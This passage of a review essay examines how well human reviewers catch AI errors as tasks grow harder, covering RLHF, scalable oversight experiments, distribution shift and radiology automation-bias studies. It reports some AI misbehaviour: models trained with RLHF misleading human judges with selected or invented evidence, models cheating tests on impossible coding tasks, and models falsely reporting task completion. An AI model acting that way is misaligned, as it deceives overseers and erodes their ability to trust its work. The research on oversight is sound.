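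Other studies have found clear patterns in AI errors on hard tasks. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports that models from different developers gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved science that is still changing. A reviewer with the right knowledge could learn these patterns. In Akimitsu's experiment, models without a reasoning mode repeated one wrong answer when the irrelevant passage misled them, while reasoning models switched between answers. Averaged over all the models, consistency hardly changed.

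How regular the errors are on harder tasks therefore seems to depend on the model and on what makes the task hard. This regularity also affects which checks are worthwhile. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's attempts at a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. Asking the same system again thus helps only with inconsistent errors, and asking a different system may not help with consistent ones if it shares the first system's misconception.

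### How training selects errors that people miss

Training can also change which errors a model makes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. The first model learns to avoid errors that raters notice, but an error they overlook earns the same reward as a correct answer, so training does not discourage it.

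The easy tasks in the first section's example show how this selection could work. Per 100 outputs, the system made 8 errors of kind A (such as the false citation) and 2 of kind B (such as the missing authority), and the reviewer caught 90% of kind A and 30% of kind B. If training removed exactly the errors that such a reviewer would catch, 0.8 errors of kind A and 1.4 of kind B would remain, and kind B's share of the errors would rise from 20% to 64%. A reviewer with the same skills would then catch only 52% of all errors, compared with 78% before training.

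The reviewer is still better off, missing only about 1.1 errors per 100 outputs instead of 2.2. This kind of selection makes review look worse even though the outputs improve. The danger is greater if the model learns to replace errors that people catch with errors that they miss, because the total number of errors may not fall. This seems more likely on hard tasks, where a model that cannot find the right answer can still raise its score by making a wrong one more convincing.

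In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect with two small language models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Reviewers had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

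For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and one on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average and kept them simple.

After training, people approved more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were correct barely more often. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right. On the reading task, it rose by 24.1 percentage points, from 41.0% to 65.1%, when the reward was based on similar arguments. On programming, it rose by 18.3 points. The people who judged the programs reported that the trained model made fewer of the common errors they usually checked for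 and wrote code that was harder to read. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that major bugs in the experiment may explain much of this result. During training, the code cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length, so the model rarely had the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not check the facts and could reward an argument only for sounding right.

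When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one version of the reading experiment, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward, and they found no evidence for the original claim. They also changed other things, including the model, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming experiment. They accept that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but dispute that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

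The 24.1-point figure is therefore weak evidence about models trained in the usual way. It may be more relevant where raters judge without reading the source, as hurried people sometimes do. The programming result is harder to assess. Its reward imitated the checks that people make, so the trained model predictably made fewer of the errors those checks would catch. The experiment suggests what happens when a reward covers only the usual checks, but it does not show how closely real training resembles this.

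Separately, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to be warmer raised their error rates on factual and medical questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points. This was a substantial increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The result shows that training for a quality people like can make a model less accurate, but not whether people were worse at noticing the additional errors.

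### Mistakes unlike human ones

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that a reviewer's experience of catching colleagues' mistakes may be of limited use with AI systems. They examine the use of AI agents for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of that research has no clear test of success, and human judgement about it can be systematically wrong, so errors may survive even careful review.

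AI agents work differently from people, so they may make "alien mistakes", which no person would make and a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might design a test of whether another AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and name the file "scheming_test.py". The system can see from the file name what the test is for, which may spoil the test. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer who concentrates on the test's design may never look at the file name.

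Bowkis and colleagues also point to the selection described above, which they call optimisation pressure. They expect human feedback to make AI-written research look correct to human judges, which would leave the kinds of errors people miss. They add that some future work may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

The paper argues for all of this but contains no experiment comparing how often reviewers catch AI errors and human errors in similar work. It does cite measurements by the developers of two AI models, using coding tasks that had no valid solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. The two figures describe different behaviours, so they do not show which model is more trustworthy.

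The only honest result on an impossible task is a report that it cannot be done. These figures show that models often produce something else, so a reviewer of very hard work has to consider false reports of success as well as ordinary mistakes. The mix of errors therefore changes with difficulty if such reports are rarer on easier tasks. Bowkis and colleagues write that this behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder, but the two figures cover only impossible tasks and so cannot show the trend. The figures also do not show that reviewers would be fooled, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors of this sort are relatively easy to catch.

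There is some evidence that AI errors fall in different places from human ones. Li and colleagues took all the scenes that either of two video models got wrong and calculated the share that both got wrong. This overlap was 0.41 on average between two models and 0.26 between a model and people. But this does not make the models' errors harder to notice, since an error can stand out because no person would make it. The parents who saw odd answers from the chatbot Dewey lost more confidence in it than those who saw understandable mistakes.

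Training may select for AI errors that are both strange and hard to notice. Raters would object to conspicuous errors, and training would remove them, but strange errors would survive in places where nobody looks, such as the file name. Whether this happens often enough to matter would need to be tested. For research on reviews of AI work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can judge reliably but other people cannot. Researchers could then check non-specialists' reviews against the specialists' verdicts.

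## How well people catch errors on tasks beyond their knowledge

Suppose the firm starts using its AI system for patent disputes over gene therapy, a field the lawyer has never practised in. The lawyer cannot tell directly whether the arguments in these briefs are right, but can judge whether a brief sounds plausible, check the parts that need no special knowledge (such as dates and quotations), consult outside sources, or trust the system. Reviewers who move to harder tasks will often be in this position, and how well they catch errors will then depend on how well these substitutes work.

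Scalable oversight is research on methods that let a weaker judge, such as a person, reliably evaluate a stronger AI system, even as the system improves. In one proposed method, debate, two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested simpler methods on people who lacked the relevant knowledge and re-examined an earlier result that had made such methods look promising.

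### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people talk to a language model while answering difficult questions. These participants did better than either the model alone or people without it. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information.

Recchia and colleagues looked at how participants had handled 399 factual questions. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's group repeated the experiment with a stronger model. It did not appear for questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full and so could not answer from knowledge.

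Recchia and colleagues suggest a simple explanation: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The message counts cannot prove this, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and such questions more often end in a wrong answer however useful the talking is. But the strategy would be enough to beat both the person and the model, without any skill at judging the model's answers:

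team accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *a*

Here *k* is the share of questions the person knows, and *a* is the model's accuracy on the rest. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is 70% accurate both on those questions and on the rest. The team gets 30 + 49 = 79 right. That is 9 more than the model alone, because the person corrects the model's 9 errors on the questions they know but catches none of its 21 errors on the rest.

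If the questions get harder and the person knows only 5 of them, the hit rate drops from 30% to 5%, even if the model is as accurate as before. The person also contributes less when the model is better. With the original questions and a model that is 95% accurate, the team gets only 1.5 more right answers than the model alone. The gain disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), says of Bowman's result that people probably helped because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

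If a firm's lawyers and AI system together outperform the system alone on memos, the firm could easily conclude that the lawyers are good at spotting bad drafts, when they may only be good at the law that the memos cover.

### Asking the model and searching the web

To see what people can do when they know very little, Recchia and colleagues wrote or adapted two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking freely to a GPT model from 2023. Half first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

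The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. People who had also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 75% without catching a single error. A group that scored 69% must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. For example, if they caught 10 of 25 wrong answers, they also rejected 16 of the 75 right ones. The extended version adds that reading both arguments improved people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong. This means they caught more of its errors, although their overall score was still no better than the model's.

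The main experiment gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom more time and better sources. They answered 48 questions over several weeks. They first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a last estimate. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer.

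GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggested questions and 74% without them, a difference that was not significant. After 20 minutes of research per question, they did about as well as they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But many said they had found nothing against GPT-4's answer and had taken this as support for it. One, who had become surer of a wrong answer about hearsay evidence, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

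Finding no error in an answer is good evidence that it is right only if the search would probably have exposed an error. The table shows how confident a person should be in an answer after finding no error, starting from GPT-4's 75% accuracy. It assumes that searches never find evidence against a right answer.

| Chance that the search exposes a wrong answer | Probability that the answer is right if the search finds nothing |
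|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 10% | 77% |

When the lawyer checks a memo in a familiar field, the search probably resembles the one in the first row. In gene therapy patents, it may be more like the one in the last row, because the lawyer does not know where to look for a contradiction or might not recognise one. A lawyer who has learned from memos that finding nothing wrong means the draft is sound could therefore become much too confident in the patent briefs. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not compare easy questions with hard ones.

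Participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their own research, although even a weak search should slightly lower confidence on average if people interpret what they find correctly. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, suggesting that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if its final answer did not follow. However, everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment does not show whether the same sources would have misled people who had not seen it. There were also only 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with unusually misleading sources could have affected the result.

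GPT-4's suggested questions may have failed to help because many of them were not useful. For each wrong answer, a specialist judged which of the six questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. On average, 39% were, and even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. In the first of two groups of recruits, people with the suggestions did significantly worse than people without them, but the second group showed no such difference. Recchia and colleagues think the extra work may have led some participants to go through the suggestions mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

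Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on questions with two possible answers, and they write that the results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Confirmation bias might be weaker with stronger methods such as debate, or with expert judges. Their experiments did not test whether a method still works as problems get harder and models more capable, and they want future studies to do so.

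### Checking the parts

People also added little in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which, unlike *Confirmation Bias* with its 2023 models, used the more recent GPT-5-mini. Its 1,886 questions came from nine existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. Excluding one test that the model had nearly mastered, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of a few people. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. Sending questions to people when the AI was unsure raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points, because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right.

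The researchers also looked at 122 questions on which the AI had particularly low confidence. People answered 28.4% of these correctly on their own, and 38.3% when they saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. The AI alone answered 37.7% correctly, so the assisted people's lead over it was less than one question out of 122.

Most of their improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, but only by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. The AI was right on about 38% of the questions, and these accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total improvement. People may have achieved the smaller gain without finding a flaw in the AI's first answer, because its second suggestion was sometimes right. But they generally paid more attention to the first suggestion and discounted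 the second, even when the second was correct.

Another method had people check smaller parts of each question. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and gave people the least certain fifth to check. It then combined all the answers. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, 18 points on a very difficult academic exam, and 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the 122 questions were spread across eight tests.

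The same method scored zero on all three deception tests, in which the reviewer had to decide whether someone in a conversation, or an AI system at work, was acting deceptively. GPT-5-mini divided the material by topic, for example into questions about gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether anything seemed suspicious. Similarly, a lawyer could check every paragraph of a brief and still miss an omitted authority, because the omission isn't in any one paragraph.

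Without assistance, people judged 83.3% of cases correctly on one deception test, compared with 81.7% for the AI, and were good at noticing social manipulation. On another, they recognised signs familiar from everyday fraud but missed sabotage hidden in routine operations, which the AI was better at finding. Judging plausibility therefore seems to work best when the error resembles something people know from ordinary life. It is less promising for technical errors, especially if training makes wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues suspected it does. The participants were not specialists, and the researchers note that experts might do much better on the science questions and the academic exam.

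### When the data are unfamiliar to the AI

A task can also become harder for an AI system because it differs from the system's training data. For example, a medical system trained on adults may do worse on children, even if a doctor finds both equally easy to diagnose. Researchers call this change a distribution shift and the unfamiliar cases "out-of-distribution". Experiments with unfamiliar data come closer than most to testing what happens when a reviewer's AI system starts making more errors.

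Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, created such shifts deliberately. For two tasks, they trained simple AI models to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or violate the terms of pretrial release, leaving defendants younger than about 25 out of the training data. For a third task, they trained a model to predict a person's profession from a short biography, using only the longer biographies for training. On unfamiliar cases, the models' accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points in the defendant tasks and about 7 points in the profession task.

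Online workers studied at most six examples with the correct answers, then judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases with advice from an AI model. On familiar cases, they tended to do worse than the model alone in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, and people sometimes did slightly better than the model in the tasks about defendants.

A smaller gap does not mean that people made better decisions, because the model also got worse. If the model's accuracy falls from 68% to 58% and the accuracy of people using its advice falls from 64% to 57%, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1 even though people make more mistakes.

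Better evidence comes from how people responded to the models' errors. In the tasks about defendants, people accepted a smaller share of the wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. But they also agreed less with the models' predictions overall, so part of the improvement may have come from general doubt rather than better detection. In the task about professions, people agreed with the model more on unfamiliar cases, possibly because the unfamiliar biographies were shorter and gave them less information for forming their own opinion.

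Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. These participants found the AI more useful, but their decisions were no more accurate, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with it. An earlier study, *Misplaced Trust* (2020), found that four kinds of information about a system all increased people's trust in its recommendations. Learning more about an AI system can therefore make reviewers more comfortable with it without helping them find its errors.

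Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, found that people relied more on a model when the data differed from its training data, although it performed worse on such data. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, call this result surprising. It seems to conflict with the results from the tasks about defendants, but it resembles the result from the task about professions.

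Two opposing effects could explain the difference. If people can see that a prediction makes no sense, they will trust the model less as it gets worse. But if the unfamiliar cases are also hard for people, they may trust their own judgement less and rely more on the model. The same drop in the AI's accuracy could then make reviewers more careful where errors are easy to see and less careful where they are not. This is a conjecture, because no experiment here varied the difficulty of checking independently of other factors.

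*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports that when people receive little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure of the answer. A lawyer who agrees with an AI system on nearly every memo may therefore trust it on gene therapy patents, even though all of the lawyer's evidence about the system comes from cases where the lawyer already felt sure of the answer.

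People can learn where an AI system makes errors on unfamiliar data if they can judge its outputs. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to act as moderators using an AI model that detects toxic comments. The workers searched for keywords, looked at the model's decisions and wrote rules for when to trust it, for example on comments containing a particular insult. These rules, in effect a written error model, increased the share of flagged comments that were toxic, both for a model trained on similar comments and for one trained on different ones.

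For the model trained on different comments, however, finding where it worked best still gave worse results than flagging comments by keywords without any AI. The workers could also judge for themselves whether a comment was toxic, whereas reviewers cannot judge the AI's answers themselves on tasks beyond their knowledge.

People's ability to understand the input also mattered in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021). Participants saw a score of how familiar each case was to a medical AI model, which helped them decide when to trust its output. With practice, they learned to tell which cases were familiar to the model. They learned this best for images and worst for motion sensor data, which is much harder for people to interpret.

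### When the reviewer is wrong

On tasks at the limit of human knowledge, even experts may reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked leading physicists for 50 research problems with unpublished solutions. One of the best physicists in the relevant specialty could typically solve a problem in about a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. Each problem had a checkable answer, usually a number, that an AI agent could not easily guess.

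The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers initially thought it had failed several more, but when they looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, the agent's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

When a reviewer and an AI system disagree, the AI is less likely to be at fault the more accurate it is. If a reviewer works out each answer independently and is wrong 5% of the time, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time is at fault in 89% of their disagreements, leaving aside cases where both are wrong. An AI that is wrong only 2% of the time is at fault in 28% of them. A reviewer who learned on the weaker system to treat every disagreement as an AI error would be wrong about 72% of disagreements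 with the stronger one, even though their own skill had not changed.

Reviewers can also make more mistakes as tasks get harder, and their error rate may rise faster than the AI system's. For example, a lawyer reviewing a patent brief might mistake an unfamiliar legal argument for an error and remove it, even though it is the strongest part of the brief.

The AI agents also made different kinds of errors. Two of the weaker ones took formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime from a published paper and applied them to a four-dimensional problem, a mistake that would have been obvious to an expert. The second-best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, made subtler errors. On one problem, it took the starting data from a relevant paper even though the problem specified different data. Someone who didn't know the physics could have caught this by comparing the numbers in the solution with those in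 the problem, but only if they had thought to check.

These problems were concrete calculations, and Chandra and colleagues stress that choosing worthwhile questions and turning them into calculations is a large part of research. Calculations are also well suited to review, because specialists can rework a solution until they agree on the answer. Even so, the researchers found the physicists' errors only after rechecking cases where they thought the AI had failed. A reviewer who does not recheck such cases will count the AI's correct answers as errors, add them to their error model, and become more likely to reject similar answers in future.

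## Evidence from radiology

Radiologists who use AI are expert reviewers, and many work with the same system every day for years, so they have time to learn which errors it tends to make. The images range from easy to very hard, and researchers can grade their difficulty by counting how many radiologists miss a given cancer. A biopsy or later screening usually shows whether cancer was present. Researchers can therefore collect images with known answers and see which AI errors radiologists catch, which is much harder to do with legal briefs.

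A reader is anyone who interprets medical images. A reader's sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whom the reader recalls for further tests, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the reader does not recall. Sensitivity in signal detection theory is a broader measure that also accounts for false alarms. A reader's sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed is the hit rate for that kind of AI error.

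### What radiologists learn from daily use

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays daily for four years and read an average of about 31 a day. One said, "We've learned what it often gets wrong and check those again." Others described the same habit and said they moved faster through findings where they considered the AI reliable. They could name recurring causes of false alarms, such as nipple shadows, heart monitor leads, and bone.

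So these radiologists believe they have an error model that guides their checking. The interviews lasted 20 to 30 minutes and did not test whether the extra checks caught errors.

The errors the radiologists named were also mostly false alarms, which are easier to notice than missed abnormalities because the AI marks them. Several radiologists said they first read the image alone, then looked at the AI's output and went back to any area where they and the AI disagreed. This routine can reveal an AI miss only if the radiologist has already seen the abnormality. Agreement may also end the search, since one radiologist said that if the AI flagged the same area that had caused concern, "then we're done". Radiologists probably overlook more on hard images, so their sense of the AI's errors may be least complete there.

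### Easier and more difficult cancers

Before modern AI, many clinics used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that places marks, or prompts, on suspicious areas of an image. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms (breast X-rays), 60 of which showed cancer, once with prompts and once without. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether this average concealed opposite effects. They graded both the cancers and the readers:

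difficulty of a cancer = share of readers who missed it without prompts

discriminating ability of a reader = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Ability runs from 0, for someone who recalls patients at random, to 1, for a perfect reader. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues then estimated how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without prompts. The difference is the effect of the prompts.

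| | 44 less discriminating readers, 45 easier cancers | 6 most discriminating readers, 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software marked correctly | 37 of 45 | 4 of 15 |
| Sensitivity without prompts | 89.8% | 40.4% |
| Change in sensitivity with prompts | +1.6 points | −14.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | +0.3 to +2.8 | −25.7 to −3.4 |

The small gain applied to 1,980 readings (44 readers times 45 cancers), so it amounts to about 32 more correct recalls. The loss applied to only 90 readings and amounts to about 13 fewer correct recalls. With prompts, the best readers' sensitivity on difficult cancers fell to about 26%, below the 29% that the other readers achieved without prompts.

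Human projection would have worked fairly well for these readers, since the software mostly missed the cancers that people missed. Newer systems show a similar pattern. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its highest risk score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, so not all of these lower scores are errors that a reader could have caught. Still, a system that fails on the same cases as its readers gives them little help with the cancers they are likely to miss.

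The 14.5-point loss is uncertain because the reanalysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues let the data determine the form of their statistical model, then separated easy from difficult cancers, and better from weaker readers, after looking at a plot of the results. Dividing lines chosen this way can exaggerate a difference. The loss is also based on only six readers, selected for doing well without prompts. Some of them may have been lucky in those sessions and would have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck had much influence, because discriminating ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated.

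Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked separately at the cancers that the software had marked correctly and those it had not. This is a further problem for explanations that blame missing prompts. The evidence about missing prompts comes from an earlier experiment by the same researchers.

### When a blank image looks reassuring

Of the radiology studies here, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) came closest to testing transfer. In the British trial, the software had missed about 30% of the cancers. Twenty readers from that trial then judged 60 new mammograms with prompts. Thirty of these showed cancer, and the software had missed 20 of them. The new cancers were also harder for people to detect. The researchers did not tell the readers that the software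 would do worse, and made the new set resemble the old ones so that the readers would not notice. Another 19 readers judged the same mammograms without prompts.

| Share of correct decisions | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy patients with marks | 92% | 87% |
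| Healthy patients with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The biggest difference was for cancers with no marks. The software typically placed about two marks on each case, most of them on harmless features, so an unmarked case stood out. In each set of 60 mammograms in the original trial, 1 or 2 of the unmarked cases were cancers and 6 to 11 were healthy, so the chance that an unmarked case was cancer was between 8% and 25%. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, or one in three, so readers who had learned that an unmarked case was probably healthy were relying on a much weaker sign.

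Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could have led readers to miss cancers. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly and never seen the abnormality, or they may have seen something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The software was designed to draw attention to features, not to judge them, so readers were not meant to use it in this second way.

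The figures for healthy patients suggest that a general reluctance to recall played a part. Readers recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers with prompts and 46% without. For unmarked healthy patients, the rates were 6% and 12%. Both rates fell by about half with prompts, as they would if readers required stronger evidence before recalling anyone whose image was unmarked. In signal detection terms, this is at least partly a change in response bias.

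Some readers did not notice that the software had become much worse. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, and four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Eight thought the new cases were at least as easy to read as the old ones. Five found the prompts more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. The readers' training session for the original trial had included examples of inappropriate prompts, which may have taught them to question the software's marks but not to doubt it when it marked nothing.

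The experiment has important limits. The two groups were made up of different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding them still leaves a large gap, since readers caught 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with prompts and 54% without. Everyone who used the prompts had also taken part in the trial, so the experiment cannot separate the harm caused by expectations learned on the earlier mammograms from the harm that would have affected anyone using the software for the first time.

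A more recent experiment suggests that this effect does not require long experience with a system. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme judged 60 mammograms without AI and judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. They had a median of 14 years' experience reading mammograms, but *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that they had made only limited use of AI support. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

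On the 14 healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported that in one of these cases, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without AI but only two did with it, even though the AI had marked the image in three places. As in the older experiment, readers with computer support recalled fewer patients of both kinds. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so some of the change may come from reading the same images again.

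Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the whole loss of sensitivity, so readers may also have seen some of the abnormalities and dismissed them. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations more accurately with AI than without it. But they spent less time on the parts of the breast that the AI had not flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

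In clinical use, the kinds of cases an AI system gets wrong can change without notice. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI system performing well might overlook a change after a software update to the system or the mammography machine. When British clinics tried out Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that the new images differed enough from the earlier data that the system's threshold needed adjusting. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of representative cases rather than rely on radiologists to notice changes.

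### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

An AI system can also suggest a diagnosis instead of marking an area. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

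| Mammograms rated correctly | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the correct rating, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases could not have told the groups apart. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. When the suggested rating was too high, the study's measure of bias toward the suggestion was more than three times as large for inexperienced radiologists as for very experienced ones.

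These percentages probably do not apply to everyday screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate in the main part of the experiment (30%) was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The researchers also did not test radiologists without AI, as the trade site Diagnostic Imaging noted, so it is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without the wrong suggestions. Every participant saw ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show whether that run made them more trusting.

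Experience seemed to protect readers more in Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in brain arteries, in 20 scans. They read each scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Before starting, they saw five examples in which the AI was right. In half of the scans, the AI flagged at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

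Without AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 63.3% of their ratings that the spot was harmless. When the AI flagged it, the share dropped to 23.3%. For the three very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both with and without AI. The AI did help the inexperienced readers find real aneurysms, raising the share they found from 69% to 100%.

The very experienced readers may have resisted the AI here because a flag on an artery is easy to check. The reader can look at the spot and decide whether it is an aneurysm or something else, such as a loop in the vessel. A suggested BI-RADS rating sums up the whole mammogram, so the reader has nothing as specific to check. This explanation is untested, and the study had only three very experienced readers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

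The aneurysm study also focused on false alarms. Many of the participating readers trusted that the manufacturer had designed the AI to find nearly every aneurysm, and they worried little about what it might miss. Experienced readers with the same attitude could be good at rejecting the AI's false alarms but bad at catching its misses, as the British mammography readers were.

Specialty training seems to matter in much the same way as experience. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among early-stage trainees, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among advanced ones.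 The trainees saw no images, so the study tested their judgement but not their ability to spot abnormalities.

"Experienced" in these three studies means experienced in radiology. The studies suggest that reviewers who can judge a case for themselves are harder to mislead, which would help on any case within their ability. None of the studies compared people who had learned a particular AI system's errors with people who had not, so they do not show whether knowing those errors offers similar protection, or whether that protection lasts when the cases get harder.

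### A large trial with good results

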